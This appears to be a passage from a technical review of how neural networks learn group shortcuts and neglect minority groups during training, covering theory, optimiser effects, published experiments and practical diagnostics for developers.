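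where $L(p)$ is the length of rule $p$ and $N$ is the number of examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the group rule takes 100 bits and the task rule 1,000, and that the task rule needs no corrections. If the group agrees with the label 70% of the time, its corrections cost about 0.88 bits per example, and the task rule becomes shorter overall after roughly 1,020 examples. If they agree 95% of the time, the corrections cost only 0.29 bits and the change comes after about 3,140.

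In experiments with coloured digits, networks switched from one signal to the other much as this calculation predicts. The theory also implies that, with still more data, a network can learn complicated cues that improve its predictions on the training population but fail elsewhere. More data therefore helps against a simple group signal but may not help against a complicated one.

### What makes a signal easy to learn

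Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns before complex ones. According to research that *Position* reviews, networks trained with SGD first learn differences between the average inputs of each class, then how pairs of features vary together, and only later more complex statistics. *Position* also suggests that networks may instead favour frequent patterns, and that simple patterns may happen to be the frequent ones. Changing how often a group cue occurs would help under either explanation, but if simplicity matters in its own right, a network can still learn a rare group cue before the task when the cue is simpler.

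In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a signal's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how readily a network can extract it from the input. They built datasets with a core signal that was right 90% of the time and a less reliable shortcut that they enlarged to make it easier to extract. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time but 64 times as large, networks relied on it more than the best possible classifier would, and deeper networks did so more than shallow ones. In an image version, ResNet-18 relied too heavily on the larger of two coloured shapes even when the smaller one predicted the label better.

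Hermann and colleagues count only the reliance on the group that exceeds the best possible classifier's, because some reliance improves accuracy when the task is uncertain, as in the noisy version of the two-input example.

For very wide networks, theory gives the speed of learning a simple form. Lim and colleagues use a standard approximation in which the error splits into independent components, and each shrinks as

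$$e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$$

where $\eta$ is again the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ is a number that depends on the network and the inputs. In the two-input example the two values of $\lambda$ are about 16.2 and 0.83, so the component that consists mostly of the group signal is learned some 19 times as fast as the other. Lim and colleagues found a similar ordering in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which most blond people are women. In small networks trained to recognise blond hair, the fastest components responded to the edges of the face or the background more than to the hair. Across their datasets, the shortcuts were less predictive of the label than the intended signals but more available.

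Availability also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser that developers have adopted for some large language models because it trains faster. SGD tends to learn signals one at a time, strongest first, while Muon learns them at about the same rate. The researchers marked each handwritten digit with a single pixel whose position indicated which digit it was. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the shape of the digit for much longer than Muon did. When they made the pixel brighter, Muon relied on the shape for longer, because the pixel was now the strongest signal and SGD learned it first. Neither optimiser is safer in general, and a result obtained with one may not hold for the other.

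### When the group signal holds back the task

In the two-input example, the group signal fades without any intervention. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that a network can instead remain dependent on such a signal for an entire training run. In their task, exclusive-or (XOR), two inputs are each +1 or −1, and the label indicates whether they differ. Neither input alone predicts the label better than chance. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a small share $\lambda$ of examples, and the rest of the $d$ inputs are noise. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the learning speeds above.) The network has two layers and trains by SGD on a fresh batch at every step.

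The weights on the shortcut grow exponentially almost from the start. The weights that combine the two task inputs also grow, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, so they stay far behind. The network soon becomes confident on aligned examples, which make up nearly all of the data, and the task weights then grow drastically more slowly. By the step at which the network would have learned XOR without the shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% on aligned examples and zero on conflicting ones as the number of inputs grows.

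The slowdown comes from the logarithmic loss, under which an example's pull on the parameters is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. Suppose the group matches the label 90% of the time and the model has learned to predict the label from the group with 90% confidence. The aligned 90% of examples each have a pull of 0.1 and the conflicting 10% each have a pull of 0.9, so the average is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. In a model that had learned nothing, every example would have a pull of 0.5. The pull towards the task signal is therefore only 36% as strong as it would be without the group signal. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) derives the general factor, which is $4\alpha(1 - \alpha)$ for a share $\alpha$ of aligned examples. It is 84% when $\alpha$ is 0.7, but only 4% when $\alpha$ is 0.99.

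The two-input model slows down in the same way. When its group weight is 0.1, the best value for a group-only model, the task weight grows at a rate of 0.84 instead of 1. This is still fast, and the task weight can grow this way even from zero. The XOR network, by contrast, has to combine two inputs that are useless separately, so the growth of its task weights depends on their current size, and suppressing them early keeps them small. The two-input model's loss also has a single lowest point, which gradient flow must eventually reach, whereas in a nonlinear network it may not reach the lowest point. Hermann and colleagues similarly found that linear models showed little excess reliance on the more available signal, but that adding one nonlinear layer was enough to produce it.

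The XOR theorem has a narrow scope, however. It requires the share of conflicting examples to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows, and it covers a run of limited length, so it does not show that the network would never learn the task. In simulations with a fixed share of conflicting examples, LaBonte and Muthukumar found that the shortcut weights rose and then fell, and that with enough such examples several units of the network learned XOR after about 500 steps. In a simplified calculation for a single unit, the task signal then grows at a rate of

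$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1 - \lambda)\log\frac{1 - \lambda}{\lambda}$$

Reducing the share of conflicting examples from 10% to 1% makes this rate more than four times lower.

Qiu and colleagues likewise found that a network with an unlimited supply of fresh examples eventually learned the task perfectly, even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time. But delay can do lasting damage when data are limited. In their experiments with datasets of fixed size, networks that learned the task more slowly also performed worse at the end of training. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the task slowed learning, but when the two were similarly complex, the network learned them at the same time, with no separate early stage of bias.

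Learning the task may not erase the group signal. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, a shortcut that was right about 60% of the time faded from the network once it had learned the task, but a more reliable shortcut remained, mostly in separate units, even after long training. A model can therefore make accurate decisions and still contain a working detector for the group.

Conversely, a network can learn a task signal without using it in its decisions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits an earlier experiment in which each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Each half determined the label perfectly, so no examples conflicted. The trained networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change them. Yet an analysis of how the weights developed shows that the networks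 had also learned the photograph's signal. Behaviour on aligned data alone is therefore weak evidence of what a network has learned.

### Real demographic groups

Image inversion can be recognised almost perfectly, but demographic attributes vary greatly in how easily they can be recognised. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) trained classifiers to identify patients' sex, age, race or skin type from medical images. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition. The scores ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays.

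They then corrupted the training labels of one group by marking 25% of its sick patients as healthy, and tested the resulting models on correct labels. The corruption caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy only where the group was highly recognisable, with a score of about 0.9 or more. A model that can tell the groups apart can learn a separate, faulty rule for the mislabelled group. Otherwise it has to apply one rule to everybody, and the correct labels of the other group largely protect the mislabelled one.

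A network can easily recognise a group even when people cannot see it. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) trained networks to identify sex and race from brain scans. The networks succeeded in most cases, although the tests included only 17 to 39 Black subjects per dataset. They also trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease on data in which the diagnosis was unevenly distributed between the sexes, and tested them on data with the opposite imbalance. Accuracy generally fell for the combinations of sex and diagnosis that had been rare in training. The drop for race was smaller, but the available scans also allowed only a smaller imbalance.

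Both studies examined finished models, so they show that demographic signals can be strong enough to matter, but not whether the networks learned the group before the task.

### A practical test

A developer can check the order directly by comparing how quickly a small model learns each signal:

1. Select a subset of the data in which every combination of group and label is equally common. Otherwise a model could predict the label by recognising the group, or the group by recognising the label, and the comparison would mean little.
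2. Train one copy of a small network to predict the label and another to predict the group, with the same starting parameters and the optimiser planned for the full model.
3. Measure both on held-out examples at frequent checkpoints, and compare how many steps each needs to reach the same accuracy, such as 75%. Repeat with several seeds.
4. Train a third copy on the original, biased data and plot its loss separately for aligned and conflicting examples.

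If the network learns to recognise the group much faster than the task, and the loss on conflicting examples rises while the average loss falls, an easy group signal is a likely cause of the amplification. If it learns the task first, training is more likely to dampen the bias early on, and the developer should look for another cause of the amplification.

The test needs group labels, which many datasets lack. Hall and colleagues note that developers may also have good reasons not to build a model that predicts a sensitive attribute, even for diagnosis. The balanced subset can also be very small. If 100 of 10,000 examples are conflicting, a balanced subset has at most 200 examples.

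A simpler check is possible for some artificial groups. Fazla and Hashemi cut the birds out of the Waterbirds photographs and gave a partly trained network the bird and the background separately. Its output settled much sooner for the background than for the bird. Nobody can cut a person's age or sex out of a photograph this way, because these attributes affect many of the features a model may need for the task. In medicine they can also affect the disease itself, so using the group signal is not always an error.

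Whether the group is easier to recognise than the task may depend on the model's size. Hermann and colleagues found that deeper networks relied more on shortcuts, while in Hall and colleagues' study the smallest networks amplified bias more than medium-sized ones. The test is therefore worth repeating at two or three sizes before anyone relies on the result for a much larger model.

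## Checking whether a small group has too little influence on the gradient

If group membership is no easier to recognise than the task is to learn, the group's small size may be causing the amplification. A group with 1% of the examples contributes roughly 1% of the gradient at the start of training, so gradient descent fits the other 99% first, even when there is no shortcut for the model to learn.

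In the simplest case, the model ignores the input. Suppose a dataset has 60 examples of one class for every example of the other, and the model has so far learned only how common each class is. It gives the large class a probability of 60/61 for every example. The average loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.08, but the loss on the small class has risen from 0.69 to 4.11, and the model misclassifies every example of that class.

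At the start of training, every example has the same influence on the gradient, so the large class has 60 times the total influence of the small one. Once the model has learned the class frequencies, it gives the wrong answer a probability of 60/61 on each small-class example and 1/61 on each large-class example. Each small-class example then has 60 times the influence of a large-class example, so the totals are equal. The small class gains this influence only because the model's predictions for it have become much worse.

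### Stereotypical and representative predictors

Bachoc and colleagues turn this idea into a general theory. They split the loss into two parts,

$$L = L_1 + L_0$$

where $L_1$ is the majority's term in the weighted sum of group losses and $L_0$ is the minority's. Each term includes the group's share of the data, so $L_0$ is small whenever the minority is.

Gradient descent stops at a critical point, where the gradient is zero. The paper calls a critical point of $L_1$ a stereotypical predictor, because the minority has no influence on it. It calls a critical point of the full loss $L$ a representative predictor. This predictor is representative only in the sense that all the data helped determine it, and it may still perform poorly on the minority.

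When the minority is small enough, the two kinds of predictor come in pairs that lie close together. At a representative predictor the two groups' gradients cancel, so $\nabla L_1$ is exactly as long as $\nabla L_0$. If $\nabla L_0$ is never longer than $\tau$, then $\nabla L_1$ is no longer than $\tau$ there either. Near a stereotypical predictor, $\nabla L_1$ grows with distance at a rate of about $\delta$ or more, where $\delta$ is the smallest curvature of the majority loss. The representative predictor must therefore lie within a distance of roughly $\tau/\delta$. The rigorous version of the bound is

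$$\|\hat\theta_1 - \hat\theta\| \le \frac{4\tau}{\delta}$$

where $\hat\theta_1$ is the stereotypical predictor and $\hat\theta$ the representative one. It holds under these assumptions:

- Wherever the gradient of $L_1$ is no longer than some threshold $c$, the curvature of $L_1$ is at least $\delta$ in size in every direction.
- The curvature of $L_1$ and of $L_0$ changes from place to place at a rate of at most $M$.
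- The gradient and the curvature of $L_0$ are at most $\tau$.
- $\tau$ is smaller than $c/2$, $\delta/8$ and $\delta^2/(32M)$, and the critical points are not too close to the edge of the region under study.

Group size alone doesn't determine $\tau/\delta$. In linear regression, the corresponding ratio also depends on how much each group's inputs vary. A small group has more influence if its inputs vary widely, or if the majority's inputs barely vary in some direction.

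The first assumption is hard to meet in a large network. A network with more parameters than training examples usually has directions in which the majority loss hardly changes, so $\delta$ is close to zero and the bound is of little use. Bachoc and colleagues point out that adding a very small penalty on the parameters removes perfectly flat directions from almost any loss. But $\delta$ is then still very small, and the theorem applies only to an even smaller minority. The theorem therefore describes the mechanism precisely but doesn't establish that it operates in a given network.

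To test this, Bachoc and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to tell cars from trucks, with cars making up about 3% of the images. They first trained it on trucks alone (the majority loss) and then continued with all the images. The second stage ran until the parameters had almost stopped changing, which took 469 epochs on average, yet it changed them by only 0.6% of their overall size. Two networks can therefore have almost identical parameters even though only one was trained on cars. The network may have learned to recognise most of the cars well before the second stage ended.

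### Why the majority comes first

A small step along $-\nabla L$ lowers the majority loss whenever $\nabla L \cdot \nabla L_1$ is positive. Bachoc and colleagues call the set of parameters where this holds the majority-training zone. Expanding the product gives

$$\nabla L \cdot \nabla L_1 = \|\nabla L_1\|^2 + \nabla L_0 \cdot \nabla L_1$$

The last term can cancel the one before it only where $\nabla L_1$ is no longer than $\nabla L_0$, and so no longer than $\tau$. Training on everyone therefore keeps lowering the majority loss until the majority's gradient has almost vanished. Under the theorem's assumptions, all the points where training doesn't lower the majority loss lie within $2\tau/\delta$ of a critical point of $L_1$. In these small regions, each step lowers the minority loss instead.

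In the majority-training zone, the minority loss may fall or rise. For linear regression, Bachoc and colleagues prove that the region where it rises can be large, particularly when the best parameters for the minority are far from the best parameters for the whole dataset.

They also put a lower limit on how long the process takes. If the curvature of $L$ never exceeds $\Lambda$, gradient flow cannot shrink the distance to its destination faster than $e^{-\Lambda t}$. Consider a run that passes exactly through a stereotypical predictor on its way to the representative one. The time it takes to get that far is

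$$t_{\text{stereotype}} \ge \frac{1}{\Lambda}\log\frac{\delta\,\|\theta_{\text{init}} - \hat\theta\|}{4\tau}$$

and the extra time to close all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining gap is at least $\frac{1}{\Lambda}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$.

The time to reach the stereotype grows only logarithmically as the minority shrinks, and the limit on the catch-up time doesn't depend on the minority's size. The theory therefore explains why there is a delay, but not why it should be much longer for a smaller group.

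### A model with one parameter

Bachoc and colleagues illustrate these times with a model that has a single parameter $x$. The majority loss is lowest at $x = 0$ and the minority loss at $x = 1$:

$$L_1 = \frac{x^2}{2}, \qquad L_0 = \frac{r(x-1)^2}{2}$$

Here $r$ is the imbalance, for which the paper reuses the letter $\delta$. The stereotypical predictor is 0 and the representative one is $r/(1+r)$, which is 0.0099 when $r = 0.01$.

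Suppose training starts at $x = -2$ with a step size of 0.01. The time to reach the stereotype is

$$t_{\text{stereotype}} \approx \frac{1}{1+r}\log\frac{2}{r} = \frac{\log 200}{1.01} \approx 5.25$$

which is about 525 steps. (The paper's table prints the divisor as 101, but its answer of 5.25 is correct for 1.01.) Closing 99% of the remaining gap takes roughly another 455 steps. If the minority is a hundred times smaller, with $r = 0.0001$, the model needs 990 steps to reach the stereotype and about 460 more to catch up.

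In the example, the catch-up phase helps the minority very little. The minority's squared error, $(x-1)^2$, falls from 9 to 1 as $x$ moves to the stereotype, because at first both groups' gradients push $x$ in the same direction. The catch-up phase then reduces the error only to 0.98. A single parameter cannot fit both groups, so the representative predictor is a compromise that hardly differs from the majority's optimum. Training for longer helps the minority much only if the model can fit both groups, which a larger model may be able to do.

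The result also depends on the starting point. If training starts at $x = 0.5$, the parameter moves steadily down towards 0.0099 and never reaches the stereotype. The total loss falls by 96%, while the minority's squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.98 and stays there. The theory predicts a delay followed by a catch-up for runs that pass through or near a stereotype on the way to a solution that fits the minority better. It doesn't imply that bias keeps growing for as long as the total loss falls, but this run shows that a group's loss can keep growing that long when the model cannot fit both groups.

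### Why the minority can get worse at the start

Francazi and colleagues derive a condition for when a step harms the minority. For a small step of size $\eta$, the minority loss changes by approximately

$$-\eta\,\|\nabla L_0\|^2\,(1 + C\cos\alpha), \qquad C = \frac{\|\nabla L_1\|}{\|\nabla L_0\|}$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two groups' gradients. The minority loss falls only if $1 + C\cos\alpha$ is positive. If the gradients are equally long, this holds unless they point in exactly opposite directions. If the majority's gradient is 7 times as long, the angle must be below about 98 degrees, and if it is 60 times as long, below about 91 degrees. At that ratio, even a slight conflict between the groups makes the minority worse off. In the one-parameter model at $x = 0.5$, the gradients point in opposite directions and $C$ is 100, so the minority loss rises.

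Early in training, $C$ is roughly proportional to the imbalance in group sizes. Later it depends on how well the model has fitted each group, so a small group that is harder to learn can still have a large gradient. Francazi and colleagues conclude that learning depends on the ratio of the gradients rather than the ratio of the group sizes.

Francazi and colleagues trained a network on 30,000 photographs of animals and 500 of vehicles, a ratio of 60 to 1. Within the first epoch, its recall for vehicles (the share of vehicles it labels correctly) fell to 0. To test whether the lengths of the gradients were responsible, they rescaled the two classes' gradients to the same length before each step. The initial drop disappeared, and after about 200 epochs this network had already passed the best performance that ordinary gradient descent achieved in 3,500.

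Rescaling was not enough when each step used a small batch. A batch drawn from 60-to-1 data might contain 60 animals and one vehicle. The random error in an average gradient shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so the estimate for vehicles is nearly eight times as noisy as the one for animals, and much of each step points in an unhelpful direction. In an experiment with a 7-to-1 imbalance, the drop disappeared only when the researchers also compensated for this noise.

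Francazi and colleagues expect the time needed to learn the minority to grow in proportion to the imbalance, much faster than the logarithmic limit above. Their results with full gradient descent fit this. A small network took about 275 steps to reach an average recall of 70% with a 7-to-1 imbalance, and 2,200 steps with a 60-to-1 imbalance. But with SGD, it took 1,400 steps on one 7-to-1 dataset, 2,200 on another, and 1,540 on the 60-to-1 dataset. The datasets contained different classes, and the researchers tuned the training settings for each, so neither comparison isolates the effect of imbalance.

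### How long the delay lasts

Bachoc and colleagues measured the delay in ordinary training runs by recording the epochs at which overall accuracy and minority accuracy each reached a threshold, such as 90%. The delay is the difference between the two epochs as a percentage of the earlier one. If overall accuracy reaches 90% at epoch 20, a delay of 292% means that minority accuracy reaches it at about epoch 78.

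For CIFAR-10, they kept all 5,000 training images in nine classes and reduced the tenth, which served as the minority. At what the paper calls 1% imbalance, that class has 50 images, or 0.11% of the dataset. The table shows the average delay over three runs at the 90% threshold. The first three delay columns are for SGD and the last is for AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter.

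| Network | Parameters | 50 images | 500 images | 1,500 images | 50 images, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.5 million | 450% | 275% | 166% | 326% |
| SqueezeNet | 0.7 million | 270% | 203% | 150% | not reported |
| VGG11 | 9 million | 291% | 171% | 114% | 401% |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 292% | 164% | 113% | 465% |
| VGG19 | 20 million | 280% | 152% | 112% | not reported |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 157% | 86% | 68% | 369% |
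| ResNet-101 | 42 million | 145% | 90% | 64% | 220% |

Rarer classes took longer to catch up, and no network had a delay with 4,000 images. The largest networks had the shortest delays, but size is not the only factor. VGG11 has twelve times as many parameters as SqueezeNet, yet its delay was slightly longer with 50 images. With 500 or 1,500 images, VGG11 had the shorter delay. Doubling the size of the VGG network made little difference.

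The percentages depend heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 99% instead of 90%, ResNet-18's delay with 50 images was only 61%, because overall accuracy also took much longer to reach the threshold. The comparison between optimisers has the same problem, since AdamW often reached the overall threshold sooner than SGD. A larger percentage therefore need not mean a longer delay in epochs.

A run that starts from a stereotype also takes far longer than an ordinary one. On the car and truck images, overall accuracy passed 99% after about 100 epochs, but because cars made up only 3% of the data, a network can reach that figure while getting a third of them wrong. Accuracy on cars took 140 epochs to pass 99% from an ordinary random start and 600 from a deliberately unlucky one. The lower limits on training time apply to the unlucky case.

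Two further experiments used imbalances already present in the data. In the first, ResNet-18 was trained to distinguish motorways from rivers in EuroSAT, a collection of satellite photographs. The minority was the 3% of images with a bluish tint, and the delay was 45%. In the second, a network called TabNet was trained to predict whether people in Adult, a US census dataset, had high incomes. The minority was high-income women, who made up 3% of the training data, and the delay was 416%.

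The Adult result is the closest to a demographic one, but it mixes gender with income. The minority is high-income women, so a model that predicts a low income for everybody gets all of them wrong, whether or not gender has any effect. High-income men might show a similar delay, but Bachoc and colleagues include them in the majority with everyone on a low income, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of gender from that of income.

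The distinction affects the BiasAmp score. If a model learns to recognise high-income women later than high-income men, it will for a time predict high incomes for too few women, and the gap in predicted rates can exceed the gap in the data. If it learns both equally late, the gap may not widen. Wang and colleagues expect the first, harmful pattern in their marking software, but they base this on the groups' shares of the training loss, not on measurements at successive checkpoints.

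### Whether the minority really catches up

Most of these delays were measured on training data, where a model can improve its accuracy by memorising individual examples. Bachoc and colleagues also ran XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on the Adult data. As it added trees, training accuracy on high-income women, the minority group, rose from 55% to 85%, but their test accuracy rose only from 53% to 60% early on and then stayed there. For everyone else, test accuracy fell from 88% to 87%.

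Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, found a similar pattern in neural networks trained on 30 imbalanced datasets. On most of the datasets, the loss on the smaller class rose early in training and accuracy on it fell to zero. The networks eventually fitted both classes almost perfectly, but they generally remained less accurate on new examples of the smaller class. Some of the test results are very uncertain. One dataset had only seven examples of the smaller class, so a test set containing a fifth of the data would have one or two.

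In one exception, a dataset with a ratio of 110 to 1, the classes were so well separated that the network learned them at the same rate. Another dataset had a similar ratio but more than 1,290 examples of the smaller class. The network learned that class more slowly, but without an initial drop. Imbalance may therefore matter less in a large dataset than in a small one with the same ratio.

In some runs the minority does not catch up even on the training data. Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, trained a small GPT-2-style language model on Wikipedia text and treated the rarest 5% of tokens (words or pieces of words) as the minority. With AdamW and Muon, the loss on rare tokens rose sharply and then fell. With SGD, it rose throughout the experiment while the loss on the other tokens fell steadily, so the gap kept growing. The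 loss on rare tokens might have started to fall in a longer run.

Their theory suggests a reason for the difference. Let $\psi$ measure the largest influence the minority can have on the gradient. The majority is certain to benefit from each step of gradient descent until the total gradient shrinks to a length proportional to $\psi$. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the square of the gradient's length, so this phase can last up to a limit proportional to $1/\psi^2$. Sign descent, a simplified version of AdamW, moves every parameter at the same speed however small its gradient, and the corresponding limit is proportional to $1/\psi$. If the minority's influence is ten times smaller, the limit is 100 times longer for gradient descent and 10 times longer for sign descent.

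These are upper limits, so they do not prove that sign descent is faster on any particular problem. When the phase ends, some possible minority could begin to benefit, but it may not be the group of interest. The experiments do agree with these limits, though. On a dataset of forest types, changing from SGD to AdamW raised early accuracy from 51% to 64% for a hidden minority that made up 1.6% of the data, but only from 88% to 91% for the majority. This is compatible with the long delays for AdamW in the table, because an optimiser can speed up learning for both groups and still leave a large relative gap between them.

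### What to log

A developer who suspects this problem should record the loss and accuracy for every combination of group and label, on both training and held-out data. Measuring each combination separately avoids the ambiguity in the Adult experiment, because the developer can compare high-income women with high-income men. The initial drop can end within an epoch, so the first few measurements should be only a few steps apart.

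To check whether group size is the likely cause, the developer can compute the average gradient over a sample from each group at each checkpoint and multiply it by the group's share of the data. The results estimate $\nabla L_1$ and $\nabla L_0$, and their lengths and the angle between them give $1 + C\cos\alpha$. A negative value means the next small step will probably raise the minority loss. Both samples should contain the same number of examples, ideally several hundred, because random error makes an average gradient look longer, especially in a smaller sample.

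| State of the run | Majority gradient | Minority gradient | Minority training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the majority | Long | Much shorter | Rising, flat or falling slowly |
| Near a stereotype | Almost zero | Short, but most of the total | High, perhaps starting to fall |
| At a compromise | Cancels the minority's | Cancels the majority's | High and flat |
| Both groups fitted | Almost zero | Almost zero | Low |

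A training run near a stereotype is easy to mistake for a finished one because a small minority barely affects the average loss. If the minority has 1% of the examples and its loss falls from 4 to 3, the average loss falls by only 0.01. Early stopping based on average loss could therefore end the run just as the minority begins to improve. The warning signs are a low, nearly flat average loss and high overall accuracy, together with poor minority accuracy and a total gradient that comes almost entirely from the minority.

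The compromise produces a similar loss curve, but with two gradients that are equally long and point in opposite directions. If both gradients are almost zero and the minority's loss is low on the training data but high on held-out data, the model has probably memorised the minority's examples.

A more direct check is to train a second model on the majority alone, with the same starting parameters and settings, and test both models on held-out minority examples. If the original model is no more accurate on these examples than the second, it has learned little from the minority training data that generalizes to new cases.

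## Judging whether longer training will help

A developer who finds a gap between groups at one checkpoint has to decide whether to keep training. The gap may be temporary, like the early peak in Hall and colleagues' image classifiers or the late learning of small groups that Bachoc and colleagues measured. It may also last, or close and reopen in favour of the other group. The outcome depends largely on a few properties of the data and the model, most of which the developer can check.

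### A shortcut learned 160 times faster

Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, worked out exactly how a group gap changes over time in an artificial problem. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers, and the examples in each group form a round, normally distributed cloud:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\pm \frac{\mathbf{v}}{\sqrt{d}},\ \Delta_{\pm} I\right)$$

The shift vector $\mathbf{v}$ puts the centres of the two groups on opposite sides of the origin. $\Delta_+$ and $\Delta_-$ are the variances within the groups. In each group, a linear rule labels an example +1 if a weighted sum of its numbers is positive, and −1 otherwise. The model is also a weighted sum. Training runs SGD on the squared loss and uses each example only once, so the model cannot memorise them.

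In the simplest version, the groups have the same size, variance and rule. The rule leans slightly towards the shift, so most labels are positive in one group and negative in the other, and group membership becomes a shortcut. The model learns the shift and the rest of the rule on two timescales:

$$\tau_{\text{shift}} = \frac{1}{\eta(v + \Delta)}, \qquad \tau_{\text{rule}} = \frac{1}{\eta\Delta}$$

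Here $v$ is the squared length of the shift divided by $d$, $\eta$ sets the step size, and one unit of time is $d$ examples. As in the two-input model, the larger input is learned first. The average squared input is $v + \Delta$ along the shift but only $\Delta$ in any other direction.

Jain and colleagues use $v = 16$, $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, which gives timescales of about 0.12 and 20. With 1,000 numbers per example, the model needs roughly 120 examples to learn the shortcut and 20,000 to learn the rule, a ratio of about 160. The shortcut alone gives the right answer for 90% of examples.

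The weights first point along the shift and later almost exactly along the true rule, so Jain and colleagues call the shortcut's effect transient. But the model's decisions improve much less than its weights. With these settings, the paper's formulas give a loss that falls quickly from 1 to about 0.36, then slowly to about 0.24. At the end, the model still gives a positive label to about 99% of the group in which 90% should have one. It misclassifies more than 80% of conflicting examples, and its BiasAmp score has fallen only from +0.10 to about +0.09.

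The groups' centres are so far apart that a small remaining weight on the shift still determines the decision in most cases. Further training would not help, because the model has almost reached the lowest squared loss possible for a linear model on these data. A developer should therefore test the model's decisions on conflicting examples, even if an analysis of the weights suggests that the shortcut has weakened.

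### When the favoured group changes

Jain and colleagues next removed the shift, so that both clouds had the same centre, and gave the groups slightly different labelling rules. A single linear model cannot fit both rules perfectly, so it must favour one group. The favoured group can change during training.

At first, the loss falls faster for the group with the larger variance, because its inputs are larger. If the variances are 1 and 0.1, the ratio of the initial speeds is roughly $\sqrt{1/0.1}$, or about 3.2. With small steps, the group favoured at the end is the one with the larger product of its share of the data and the square root of its variance. Writing $\rho$ for the positive group's share, the model ends up favouring that group if

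$$\rho\sqrt{\Delta_+} > (1 - \rho)\sqrt{\Delta_-}$$

In one of the paper's examples, the group with variance 0.1 supplies 80% of the data. The product of its data share and standard deviation is 0.8 × 0.32, or about 0.25, compared with 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 for the other group. The larger group therefore starts behind and finishes ahead, which Jain and colleagues call a crossing. If it supplied only 75% of the data, its product would be about 0.24 and the other group's would be 0.25, so the rule would predict no crossing.

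After the crossing, the smaller group's loss rises while the average loss keeps falling. The best squared size for the weights is $2/(\pi\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the group's variance, which gives 0.64 for a variance of 1 and 6.4 for a variance of 0.1. Once the squared size passes 0.64, the outputs are too large for the high-variance group but still too small for the low-variance group, so longer training helps the low-variance group at the high-variance group's expense.

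The training settings also affect which group is favoured at the end of training. Weight decay keeps the weights small, which favours the high-variance group. In a test with a two-layer network, adding weight decay was enough to make that group the favoured one. A large step size has the opposite effect. For a single group, it multiplies the final error by $1/(1 - \eta\Delta/2)$, so it raises the error more when the variance is high. Two developers with identical data but different settings could therefore end up with opposite gaps.

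### Three phases in one run

When the groups differ in position, size and variance, the favoured group can change twice. In the paper's example, the larger group has 75% of the data and a variance of 0.1, while the smaller has a variance of 0.5. The shift is large ($v = 100$). About 67% of labels are positive in the larger group and 56% in the smaller one.

Label imbalance within the groups dominates the first phase. Both groups have mostly positive labels, but their centres lie in opposite directions, so weights that raise the outputs for one group lower them for the other. Training moves the weights in the direction that fits the larger and more imbalanced group. According to the paper's formulas, the larger group's loss falls from 1 to about 0.90 and the smaller group's rises to about 1.11, while the average falls to about 0.95.

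In the second phase, variance matters most, so the smaller group improves faster and overtakes the larger one. In the last phase, group size also matters, and the larger group moves ahead again because its share multiplied by the square root of its variance is about 0.24, against 0.18 for the smaller group. The first phase is very short, with a timescale of about 0.3, compared with 167 for learning the rules. A developer who measured the gap only in the first phase and at the end would conclude that the model had favoured the larger group throughout.

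### Tests on images

Jain and colleagues tested these predictions on three image collections. With MNIST's handwritten digits, they treated 0 to 4 as one group and 5 to 9 as the other, and trained a two-layer network to detect whether a digit had been rotated. They changed the variance by scaling the pixel values. When one group supplied 10% of the images but had pixel values five times as large, the network favoured it at first and the other group later. When they also made rotated digits common in one group and rare in the other, the favoured group changed twice. Each result is an average over 100 runs.

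In the CIFAR-10 experiment, each group contained four classes of photographs. The network favoured the brighter group, so the darker one needed a larger share of the data to reach the same final loss. Changing the groups' shares had almost no effect for most of the run. The benefit of collecting more data from one group may therefore appear only near the end of training, so a short trial could miss it.

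The test on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, was closer to practice. In one case, the network had to recognise glasses, and the groups were people with and without bags under their eyes. The favoured group changed during training for this pair of attributes and two others, but not for several more. The researchers trained only the last layer of a pretrained ResNet-18, which amounts to fitting a linear model to fixed features. The result therefore supports the theory for data with realistic features, but is weak evidence about networks that learn their own features.

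### How long a shortcut can delay the task

The two timescales above come from a linear model. For the nonlinear XOR network described earlier, LaBonte and Muthukumar also estimate when the task signal overtakes the shortcut, using a simplified model of a single unit:

$$\tau^* = \frac{\log\left(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/s_0\right)}{R(\lambda)}, \qquad \gamma^* = \log\frac{1 - \lambda}{\lambda}$$

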